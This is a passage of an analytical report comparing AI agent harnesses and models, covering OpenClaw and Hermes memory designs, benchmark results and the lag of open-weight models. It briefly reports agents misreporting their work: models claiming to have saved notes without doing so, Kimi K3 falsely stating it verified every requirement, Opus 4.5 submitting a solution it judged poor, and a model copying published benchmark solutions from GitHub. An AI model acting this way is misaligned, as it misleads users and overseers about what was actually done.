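OpenClaw stayed outside OpenAI. Steinberger said it would go to a foundation, remain open source and support more models and companies. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company would continue to support the project. The foundation therefore began with a sponsor that employed the project's creator and sold competing agents. OpenClaw's licence limits what OpenAI could do with its influence, because anyone may copy the code and develop it separately.

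Contributors kept arriving after Steinberger's move. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August with work from 933 people, 569 of whom had never contributed before. It contained more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), about half of all those the project had ever merged. The team had previously published 106 releases in 230 days, then went nearly seven weeks without one while it reworked the software and its release process. If most of the changes arrived in those weeks, the project was merging more than 300 a day, which is strong evidence of activity but means people cannot have read many of them closely.

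The new version simplified installation and rebuilt the browser app. It also added shared cloud sessions, which let one person hand an agent's unfinished work to another without losing the context. OpenClaw's developers had wanted this feature for their own work on the project. Volunteers can evidently improve execution on long jobs when they run into the problem themselves.

### Products built on OpenClaw and against it

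Independent developers began rewriting OpenClaw almost at once. Li and colleagues found more than 50 derivatives within three months. Four of the most popular appeared in the two weeks before Steinberger's announcement, including a compact version in Python and one in Go for small devices. Most of these were new programs that copied the idea instead of the code.

Large companies also built on OpenClaw. NVIDIA made NemoClaw, which ClawBeat's *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* (2026) describes as a security layer on top of OpenClaw. Tencent made ClawPro for Chinese businesses, and Moonshot AI made Kimi Claw. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing ClawPilot, an OpenClaw-based desktop, among its own staff.

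Other firms developed competitors:

- Google's Gemini Spark works across Gmail, Docs and Sheets, and continues when the user's device is off.
- Meta's Muse has its own virtual machine, on which it can open websites and fill in forms.
- OpenAI's Dots, announced on 29 September, each have a cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 applications.

The three products have an advantage over an agent on a laptop because they run on company computers that stay on. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* also describes how the products retain context between jobs. Anthropic's position is less clear. It sells Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, but shortly before the launch of Dots, Root.cz's *Prichádza éra osobných inteligentných asistentov* noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was presenting its tools as continuously running personal assistants.

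An open project clearly created much of the demand for this kind of agent, and large firms followed, though it is harder to tell how much they copied. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was building on Steinberger's work and that Meta was developing an OpenClaw competitor called Hatch. But Meta tested Hatch with Anthropic's Claude and trained it on simulated versions of sites such as DoorDash and Etsy, and neither the model nor the simulated sites came from OpenClaw.

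### How Hermes and OpenClaw remember

Nous Research, which trains open-weight models, released Hermes Agent in early 2026. DWF Labs, an investment firm, dates the release to February, and Mem0 (2026), which sells memory software for agents, dates the first numbered version to 12 March. Like OpenClaw, Hermes connects to chat apps and can use many models. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* emphasises a learning loop in which the agent writes skills from experience and revises them as it uses them.

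The two projects made different choices about memory, even though both use files called MEMORY.md and USER.md.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main notes | An adjustable budget | 2,200 characters, plus 1,375 about the user |
| When the notes get too long | The file stays whole, but the model sees a shortened copy | Saving fails until the agent removes or shortens something |
| Finding older material | Search of daily notes and, if the user allows it, past sessions | Search of all past sessions |
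| Tidying up | A scheduled process called "dreaming" | A review after the agent finishes a turn |

OpenClaw keeps more and sorts it later. The agent writes detailed daily notes, and just before the harness compacts a long conversation, a hidden turn prompts the model to save anything important. A process called dreaming then scores the notes and moves some of them into long-term memory. To qualify, a note must have been useful in enough searches, on sufficiently varied questions, and must not come from an untrusted source. The user can read a diary of what changed. If the hidden turn fails, the harness compacts the conversation anyway, so the agent can lose unsaved facts.

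Hermes makes the agent choose immediately. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* puts the two files at about 1,300 tokens in total. The harness copies them into the prompt when a session begins and doesn't update that copy until the next session. This saves money because model providers charge less to reread unchanged text, but a new note may not appear in the prompt for weeks if the user stays in the same session. Mem0 calls the designs "opposite bets" because OpenClaw refreshes its notes every turn, which costs more because it uses more tokens. Mem0 sells add-ons for both, so it has no obvious reason to prefer either.

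According to Nous Research's troubleshooting advice, the most common complaint about memory is that the agent promises to remember something and has forgotten it by the next session. Usually the model wrote "I'll remember that" without calling the tool that saves a note. Small models, roughly those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, often do this, and Nous Research recommends using a stronger model to save the notes, which a small one can then read. The developers fixed another fault in the harness. Models using a "replace" command to change one detail had erased every other fact in the same note, so the developers swapped it for one that changes only the chosen words.

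Fixes like these come from watching many people use an agent. Large firms can do that too, but here the resulting code and advice are public. Nobody can tell from the designs alone which agent remembers better. Finding out would take a test over months, in which facts change and questions depend on old facts.

OpenClaw can also import notes from Codex, Claude Code and Hermes, so users of a closed agent can keep some of its memory when they switch. The import leaves out Claude Code's past sessions and project instructions.

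### The agents on sale at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives a broader picture of who was selling or publishing agents just before OpenClaw became popular. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, started with 95 candidates and selected 30 that met their criteria on 31 December 2025. Each agent had to:

- work with little supervision and make at least three tool calls by itself;
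- change things in its surroundings and handle loosely specified tasks;
- be available to the public and need no programming skill to set up;
- be useful for general work, which ruled out agents that only write code.

It also had to show some sign of importance, which could be public interest (at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars) or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several industry or safety groups.

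Of the 30 agents, 23 were fully closed. The other seven had a harness that Staufer and colleagues counted as open: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Google's Gemini CLI, n8n, OpenAI's Codex and WRITER. All seven come from companies, four of which are among the largest in technology. Seven is a generous count, because n8n's licence restricts how others may use the code, as Li and colleagues point out.

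Dependence on closed models was greater still, with almost all the agents using models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese developers that had their own models. Nine agents let users choose among providers, which makes it easier to leave any one company, but users who switch usually move to another closed model.

The selection rules favour finished commercial products. They exclude frameworks such as LangGraph, which need a programmer, and the $1 billion threshold helps large firms. OpenClaw was five weeks old at the cut-off and had attracted little attention. The index is therefore good evidence of who was packaging general agents for ordinary customers, but only weak evidence of who had invented their components.

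It also has some relevance to the idea of a network that nobody owns. Twenty of the agents supported the Model Context Protocol for using tools, but only six supported Agent2Agent for passing work to other agents, and all six were business platforms. Moltbook, a social network for agents, attracted great interest a month later, but the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it, and posting messages there doesn't show that agents can complete a job together.

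### A mixed record

Neither open nor closed developers have consistently been first. Always-on assistants largely began in the open, and closed firms followed. OpenClaw came first, OpenAI hired its creator, and within a year Google, Meta and OpenAI all had similar products. In coding agents, closed products came first. Devin was followed by the open projects OpenHands and SWE-agent, and Claude Code was followed by OpenAI and Google harnesses whose code anyone can read.

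The open and closed categories are hard to separate because people and ideas move between them. Shunyu Yao helped write the papers on ReAct, CoALA and SWE-agent while at Princeton, then joined OpenAI. OpenHands began with volunteers, some of whom later founded a company to develop it. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, and open projects adopted it. OpenClaw started as a way to use Claude, and most of the agents in the index relied on models from three firms. The supply of leading models seems to have consolidated, while harness code has become more open over the same period, partly because large firms chose to publish it.

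The record suggests that the developers with the strongest models did the most to make memory, planning and execution dependable, because better reasoning helped planning and better tool use helped memory. Open projects did more to show people what an agent could be and to spread the idea. They also found many practical faults, but no open harness in this record made an unreliable model robust.

GitHub stars are a poor measure of popularity, let alone robustness, although commentators have sometimes treated OpenClaw's popularity as evidence that it was robust. Li and colleagues compare the 12 days OpenClaw took to collect 100,000 stars with about 30 years for Linux, but GitHub opened only in 2008, so for more than half of those years nobody could have starred Linux. AutoGPT still had over 180,000 stars in April 2026, after it had become a tool for building workflows on a visual canvas.

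Li and colleagues make a better comparison. LangGraph had about a twelfth as many stars as OpenClaw, but 400 companies used it in production, while OpenClaw had no customers among the 500 largest American firms. They rightly conclude that stars do not show readiness for serious work, but counting customers is unfair to a project that sells nothing. Companies also choose software for its access controls and support contracts, so their choices are only indirect evidence that an agent finishes its work. OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all four attempts on only 58.6% of the desktop tasks described earlier.

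Claims about closed assistants need the same scepticism. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, writes that assistants promised over the decades, including Microsoft's Clippy and Cortana, could manage a demonstration or two but broke nearly everywhere else. Meta has tested having human contractors take over some of the phone calls that Muse cannot complete. OpenAI advertises 4,000 applications for Dots, but these are services an agent can connect to, not jobs it can finish five times in a row.

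## Whether ability lies in the model or in the harness

The case for large firms and the case for open source differ mainly on whether an agent's ability comes from its model or its harness. Few organisations can pay to train the model, but a small team can write the harness. The open-source harness mini-SWE-agent, for instance, has roughly 100 lines of Python. The question also matters for networks of agents, because the software agents use to find one another and hand over work is also a kind of harness, though its parts belong to many owners.

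Researchers can test whether ability lies in the model or the harness by running the same model in different harnesses and comparing the scores. They have found gaps from zero to nearly 48 percentage points. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some researchers compared two good harnesses and others compared a good one with a poor one.

### Comparisons that found little difference in success

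METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a fixed success rate. It mostly uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Triframe makes several model calls before each action. One gives strategic advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals, and only the best-rated action runs. Sceptics thought Claude Code and Codex must do much better than these harnesses, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into them.

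In February 2026, METR tested how much the harness matters by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then comparing the results with those from two other harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. To see how easily chance could explain the differences, it repeated the comparison on many random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

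METR raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, in case a shortage of tokens had held the commercial harnesses back, but the time horizon barely changed. Some failures looked like habits from working with people. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Programmers usually check on these products while they run, but a robust agent has to work without those checks.

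The test does not rule out benefits from co-training, because METR used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might work better in Codex. METR doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller improvement could still be valuable.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) also found small differences in success. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per task.

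| Harness | Solved with Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved with MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen, MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 and 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 and 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.15 million and 1.55 million |

With 50 tasks, each one is worth two percentage points, so even the largest gap, eight points, could be mostly luck. The difference in reported tokens is much larger, about 40 times between Goose and OpenCode, but it is probably overstated. With Qwen, Goose took about 18 turns per task, so its reported total works out to roughly 750 tokens a turn. A harness that resends the conversation on every call would normally use far more, so Goose's counter probably leaves something out. Vats and Golev also list differences in token accounting as a likely part of the explanation.

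Cost is a safer basis for comparing harnesses. Li and colleagues, who found that Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its top score, also recorded the cost of each run. On the CPU-only tasks of Terminal-Bench 4, running GPT-6 Astra in Pi instead of DeepSeek's harness cut the cost per task by about three quarters, from $19.94 to $4.66, and raised the share of tasks solved from 52.4% to 60.3%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that for open-weight models the harness affects cost more than accuracy. The best models now solve nearly all of the benchmark's 642 software tasks. The open-weight Kimi K3 solved 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in Codex. Scores this high leave little room for a better harness to improve them, so the benchmark would show a small effect on accuracy even if harnesses mattered a great deal on harder work.

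### Comparisons that found a large difference

Zhang and colleagues collected many results that support the opposite view, that the harness often matters more than the model. The most striking come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in different harnesses. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's generalist harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. But SWE-agent is built for this kind of code repair, so the gaps show how much a specialised harness can improve on a general one. A developer who wants an agent for varied work can't simply choose a specialised harness for each task.

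A harness with more features isn't necessarily better. In a test by the web-hosting company Vercel, also cited by Zhang and colleagues, an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after engineers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

*MacAgentBench* reports one of the largest harness effects for a recent model. Fu and colleagues compared OpenClaw with two other harnesses, a baseline and AgentS3, on 676 desktop tasks. In the baseline, the model could only look at screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. AgentS3 divides the work among several agents. OpenClaw offers a command line, Apple's scripting language and a library of skills.

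| Model and measure | Baseline | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, at least one success in four | 48.5% | 82.2% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, four successes in four | 28.4% | 50.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4, at least one success in four | 79.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4, four successes in four | 36.7% | 36.7% | 38.5% |

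Claude gained 34.5 points from OpenClaw, while GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3. Anyone who tested only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. GPT-5.4 was far ahead of Claude in the baseline but far behind it in OpenClaw.

The repeated attempts are more informative about robustness. In the baseline, Claude succeeded every time on 59% of the tasks it solved at least once. In OpenClaw that share rose to 69%, so the harness made Claude more consistent as well as more capable. For GPT-5.4 the share was 46% in both, which suggests that its inconsistency came from the model or from how the model and harness fit together.

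Most of OpenClaw's advantage came from its skill library. On tasks that a skill covered, Claude scored 89.4% in OpenClaw and 55.9% in the baseline. On tasks without one, it scored 45.6% in OpenClaw and 48.8% in AgentS3. On those same tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 33.8% in OpenClaw and 45.6% with only a mouse and keyboard. This partly supports the case for community development, because volunteers can write and share thousands of skills. It also means that the agent is much less dependable on tasks for which nobody has written a skill.

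Some models can't use a rich harness at all. Two small InternVL models scored 4.7% and 6.4% in the baseline but 0% in OpenClaw, because they could not produce tool requests in the format it needed.

A better harness can greatly improve an older model's web browsing. In *WebArena*, a test on websites modelled on real ones, GPT-4o solved 13.1% of tasks with almost no harness and 54.6% with the best one that Guo and colleagues found. They also list the WebTactix harness, which reached 74.3% with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model. Other teams' specialised harnesses reached 71.6% and 71.2% with two closed models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 respectively. The order of these three results could easily change in a controlled comparison, but the open-weight model in a good harness was at least competitive with the closed ones.

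### Why the answers differ

A grid in which several models each run in several harnesses makes it possible to separate the two effects. The total variation in the scores divides into three parts:

total variance = variance between the models' averages + variance between the harnesses' averages + the remainder.

The remaining variation in scores, which neither the model nor the harness explains on its own, is large if some models work better with particular harnesses. It also includes random variation, because an agent's score changes a little from run to run.

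Zhang and colleagues built such a grid by running GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses of increasing quality on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Li and colleagues crossed five models with four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in OpenHands and Claude Code on building complete online business software. Applying the formula to their published scores gives very different results.

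| Grid | Models and harnesses | Due to the model | Due to the harness | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 and 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues | 5 and 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Ren and colleagues | 8 and 2 | 91% | 8% | 1% |

The choice of what to compare explains most of this. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they had almost the same scores on a coding leaderboard, so the models could not account for much of the variation. Their weakest harness was also deliberately bare. It could not shorten a long history, retry a failed tool or check the work, while their best one could do all of these and return to an earlier saved state. Switching from the weakest to the best added between 8.5 and 13 points. They apply their argument only to models of similar ability, so it is useful to a company choosing between three good models but doesn't cover the case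 where one developer trains a much better model than everyone else.

The other two grids instead compare models of widely varying strength, in harnesses that are all serious products or frameworks. In *SaaSBench*, for example, scores ranged from 4.1% to 18.1% across models in OpenHands, while moving a model to Claude Code added only 1.3 to 3.4 points. METR found almost no difference between harnesses because its own are also competent. Most of the benefit of a better harness seems to come from fixing serious faults.

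The harness seems to make less difference on the same tasks when the model is stronger. According to Guo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, 77.6% in the much more elaborate OpenHands and 80.9% in Anthropic's own setup. However, the difference can return on harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 57.1% in OpenHands and 30.2% in Pi, a gap of 17 tasks out of 63.

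Some harnesses also achieve higher scores by using more computation. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness, and 76.4% in one produced by the Meta-Harness search. The median attempt used 79,000 input tokens in Terminus 2 and 755,000 in the Meta-Harness version. Terminus 2 ran out of time on 18.2% of attempts, compared with 7.9% for the other harness. A fairer comparison would give both the same amount of computation and let Terminus 2 make repeated attempts, as in the earlier experiment where repeated attempts beat an evolved harness.

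Internet access can also distort comparisons. While revising their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it appeared to solve. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. A web search tool may therefore raise a harness's programming score simply by helping the model find published solutions.

### How a harness and a model share the work of recovery

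The averages don't show how differently two models can respond to the same harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.9 points in OpenHands but lost by 30.2 points in Pi. Kimi K3's best score on each of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used came in openJiuwen, an open framework that none of the five models' developers made.

Li and colleagues looked for the reasons by reading matched runs. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box to the left in an image. It used the image editor GIMP but left out the command that closes the program, so GIMP waited for more input. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, so the call never returned and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline without a result. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing command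 and found that GIMP had, partly by luck, already saved the image. It checked the image and finished in 11 minutes.

The harness usually supplied the information and the model did the repair. Across 192 error signals in ten pairs of runs, the model began the response by itself 180 times. The outcome often depended on whether the harness had passed on the error in a form the model could use. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, and it ended 55 runs this way. In 48 of them, Kimi kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. Kimi avoided that loop in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

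A model can make up for a safeguard missing from its harness if it routinely takes the precaution itself. In Pi, which has only four tools, GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands. It also got its best scores on two of the three benchmarks with Pi. A harness with more safeguards would have been partly redundant for GPT-6 Astra, though it rescued Kimi.

The model's checking of its finished work was harder to fix through the harness. In 35 of Kimi's 45 failures on Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, it ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. The harness routinely asked it to check again before finishing, but the request did not decide the result in any matched pair that Li and colleagues read. In one case, the model had to design a simulated games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared frame 40 of the console's output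 with frame 60 of its own prediction, found no difference and declared the job done. When asked to check again, it repeated the faulty comparison. The picture was wrong in 123 of 61,440 pixels.

A harness with access to the real acceptance test could have caught this. Much everyday work has no such test, so the model has to judge whether its own check is good. That part of robustness is likely to depend on the model.

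### Building a whole product

Small differences between harnesses might add up over a long job. *SaaSBench* is a useful test of this because in each of its 30 tasks an agent must build and launch a complete business service, with a website, a database, user accounts and permissions. The requirements average 4,363 lines. An automated system then runs checks in order and skips those that depend on something already broken, so one early fault doesn't count as dozens of failures.

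All eight models did better in Claude Code than in OpenHands, averaging 11.6% compared with 9.3%. Ren and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in Codex, and concluded that commercial harnesses often beat open-source ones. They think the commercial products connect file editing, command output and error reports more closely, which leaves the model with less to keep track of. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing those features one at a time. Because Codex is open source, the result is better evidence of an advantage for well-funded developers than of an advantage for closed-source code.

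No harness came close to solving the problem, and the best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 20.7%. In a closer study of two agents, 63.5% of the product's functions failed because the software never ran stably, and another 32.1% failed because it opened but was structurally incomplete. In OpenHands, GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 36 steps and about seven minutes, while MiniMax M2.7 took 279 steps and scored slightly less. A better harness could have kept GPT-5.4 running longer, but MiniMax already ran for many steps and needed to choose better what to try.

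### A better model against a better harness

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard shows how much developers have gained from improving the model and from improving the harness. Guo and colleagues collected the entries for which they could identify both.

| What changed | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, in Terminus 2 | GPT-5, 35.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex, 64.7% | 29.5 |
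| Model, in Codex | GPT-5, 49.6% | GPT-5.5, 82.2% | 32.6 |
| Harness, with GPT-5 | Mini-SWE-agent, 33.9% | Codex, 49.6% | 15.7 |
| Harness, with GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminus 2, 64.7% | SageAgent, 78.4% | 13.7 |
| Harness, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, 58.0% | Meta-Harness, 76.4% | 18.4 |
| Harness, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI, 59.4% | TongAgents, 80.2% | 20.8 |

Among the 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, about the size of one model upgrade. In Terminus 2, upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 added 18.8 points, and upgrading again to GPT-5.3-Codex added another 10.7. GPT-5.2 in Terminus 2 scored higher than GPT-5 did in any recorded harness.

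These are public entries from many teams, so the comparisons are rough. The harness rows show the gap between the best and worst results, which tends to widen as more teams enter. The model rows cover several releases, and OpenAI may also have improved Codex between its first and last entries, in which case some of the 32.6 points come from the harness. Terminus 2 makes a cleaner comparison because it is the benchmark's own reference harness.

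The results in the table weaken the claim that firms gain an advantage from owning both the model and the harness. Claude scored lowest in Anthropic's harness, and Gemini scored lowest in Google's. OpenAI trains its Codex models to work in Codex, but GPT-5.3-Codex still scored 10.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 in Terminus 2, so at least some of a model's gains between releases carry over to another developer's harness. An outsider with access to the model can then improve the results further by using a better harness.

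Even so, model upgrades have improved performance more in total than harness changes have, and developers can't match those gains by working on the harness alone. Five models attempted the 51 hard tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* using the same simple harness, which any team could have downloaded. Kimi K3 solved 88.2% and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 52.9%.

### Whether a model can learn to do without its harness

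Models now do some of the work that harnesses used to do. BabyAGI spread planning over separate prompts, but a current model can do much of that planning in its own reasoning. Guo and colleagues expect that training will also lead models to do more of the checking and recovery. If this continues, a clever harness may help less with each new model.

Zhang and colleagues disagree. They compare the harness to the controller in an engineering system, because the model receives only the information the harness passes to it and can correct a mistake only if it gets feedback about it. They point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved. An automated search also raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% by changing only the harness. Zhang and colleagues are right that an agent needs feedback, but a very simple loop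 can provide it. The success of mini-SWE-agent with strong models suggests that much of the rest of the harness is optional on some tasks.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) studied the question more directly in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They recorded everything that happened as a harness used a small model to search for solutions, then trained a second model of the same size on these records to see whether it could do the whole search by itself.

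In the simplest experiments, the tasks were to write correctly nested brackets and to solve a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. The harness let the model back up after a mistake or explore several moves. A student the same size as the original model never caught up with that model in its harness, and more records, longer training and different formats made little difference. Larger students caught up and eventually did better. At least on problems like those it had trained on, a student of the original size could also learn a simpler harness that deleted the last few symbols after an error and tried again.

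Gai and colleagues trained models to write out different numbers of steps when solving arithmetic problems with 20 operations. Models that wrote few steps did far worse than the same models with a harness that checked each step. Models that wrote 19 or 20 steps did as well as those with the harness.

A mathematical argument helps explain these results. Suppose a building has one-way doors between its rooms, and the task is to determine whether someone can get from room s to room t. The model only has to answer whether a door leads directly from one room to another. The harness keeps a list of the rooms it has reached and queries the model about the doors out of each one until it finds t or runs out of rooms. With N rooms, this takes at most N² queries. Each query is trivial to answer, and the difficulty lies in combining the answers, which the harness does.

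Without the harness, a student model has to read the whole plan of the building and work out the answer. Its network has the same number of layers however large the building is. Computer scientists use a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰ to describe what such a network can compute. Finding a route is among the hardest problems in another class, called NL, so if TC⁰ circuits could always find one, they could solve every problem in NL. Most researchers believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it, so the result that the student can't always find a route depends on that assumption.

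A little written reasoning doesn't help. Gai and colleagues allow the student to write a number of symbols that grows with the logarithm of the input's length n, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of symbols. With k possible symbols and c·log₂n places to put them, the number of possible texts is

k^(c·log₂n) = n^(c·log₂k).

The number of possible texts is a fixed power of n, so a shallow circuit can check them all at once. The short reasoning therefore doesn't let the student solve anything the circuit couldn't already solve.

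The theorem concerns solving every possible building, so it doesn't show that agents will always need elaborate harnesses. A student might still get most ordinary buildings right. The theorem also doesn't cover long reasoning, which today's leading models use routinely. A developer can let a model absorb a search procedure by making the model larger or letting it reason for longer. Both cost money, so the expense moves from the harness to the model.

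The same pattern appeared with a real language model on competition mathematics. Gai and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that solved about 31% of the problems in a single attempt. Their harness prompted it for many solutions and then had it combine them in stages, which raised the score to 43.6% with 85 calls per problem. A student model of the same size, trained to write out the whole process in one go, levelled off near 36%. Training more of its weights helped only slightly, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap with the harness.

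For a small developer, this makes a harness a partial substitute for a larger model. With enough calls, a model that runs on modest hardware can do work that would otherwise need a model more than twice its size. A harness helps less when the model is already strong. Gai and colleagues put a similar harness around a 4-billion-parameter model specially trained in mathematical proof and found no clear gain with up to seven calls. A clear gain appeared only with a much larger harness, whose full record would have been more than five times as long as the context window they considered for training a student model.

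Model weights can't take over some of the harness's work, such as running commands, storing files between sessions, limiting spending and blocking forbidden actions. Guo and colleagues think developers could share one general version of the software that does this work and add smaller parts for each kind of task. If models take over most of the planning and recovery, every developer may end up with that shared software, and the main differences between agents will come from their models.

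## Whether open-weight models can lead or only follow

If agents come to differ mainly in their models, an agent with no closed parts will be only as good as the best open-weight model. On broad measures, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones since at least 2024. Estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months, mostly because researchers measure different things.

### Counting the days

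The lag at release is

lag = date the weights appear − first date a closed model reached the same score.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the lag between major open-weight releases since May 2024 and closed models with the same score. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced in October to put models from different years on one scale. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score.

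On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi's gap at 93 days. The gap had grown only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model, and it keeps growing until one appears. If a new open-weight leader arrives every T days, each one L days behind at release, the average gap over the whole cycle is L + T/2. With L = 64 and T = 100, that average is 114 days, so the same releases can look two months behind when measured at release or nearly four when averaged over the cycle.

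The choice of starting event also matters. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. So for 12 of the 64 days, customers could already use the model but could not download its weights.

Other leading open-weight models were further behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days, Kimi K3 by 95 and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

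### Why the measures disagree

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of its own measures, most of which give longer lags than Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also gives a longer lag. Another analysis covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private.

| Measure | Date | Lag |
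|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private ones | 2026 | 8–10 months |
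| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | November 2026 | about 2 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from how an index combines its tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model an ability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program then finds the values that best fit all the known results. A hard benchmark does more to separate strong models than an easy one, and the models need not all have taken the same tests. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is simpler. It is a weighted average of tests that the company selects.

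In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous scaling01 (2026) used both indices to estimate how far Kimi K3 lagged just after Moonshot announced it in July. Comparing neighbouring models put it about 1.5 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Fitting smooth trend lines instead gave 2.9 and 6.1 months. The estimated lag therefore ranged from about six weeks to six months, depending on the index and method.

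scaling01 trusts the ECI more, because agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index. That is a fair objection to calling the result general intelligence. For predicting which model will run a good agent, a heavy weighting of agent tasks seems reasonable, though short coding problems reveal little about long jobs.

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. An analysis of 17 benchmarks set score thresholds roughly every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such gaps, open-weight models did much better on public tests than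 on private ones. The most likely reason is that developers let public questions slip into the training data or train on very similar tasks.

Closed developers can do that too, but they have less need for a good public score to attract attention. Part of the difference also has an innocent explanation. People who run private tests often use independent hosting companies for open-weight models to keep the questions from the developer, and a host with a faulty setup makes the model look worse than it is.

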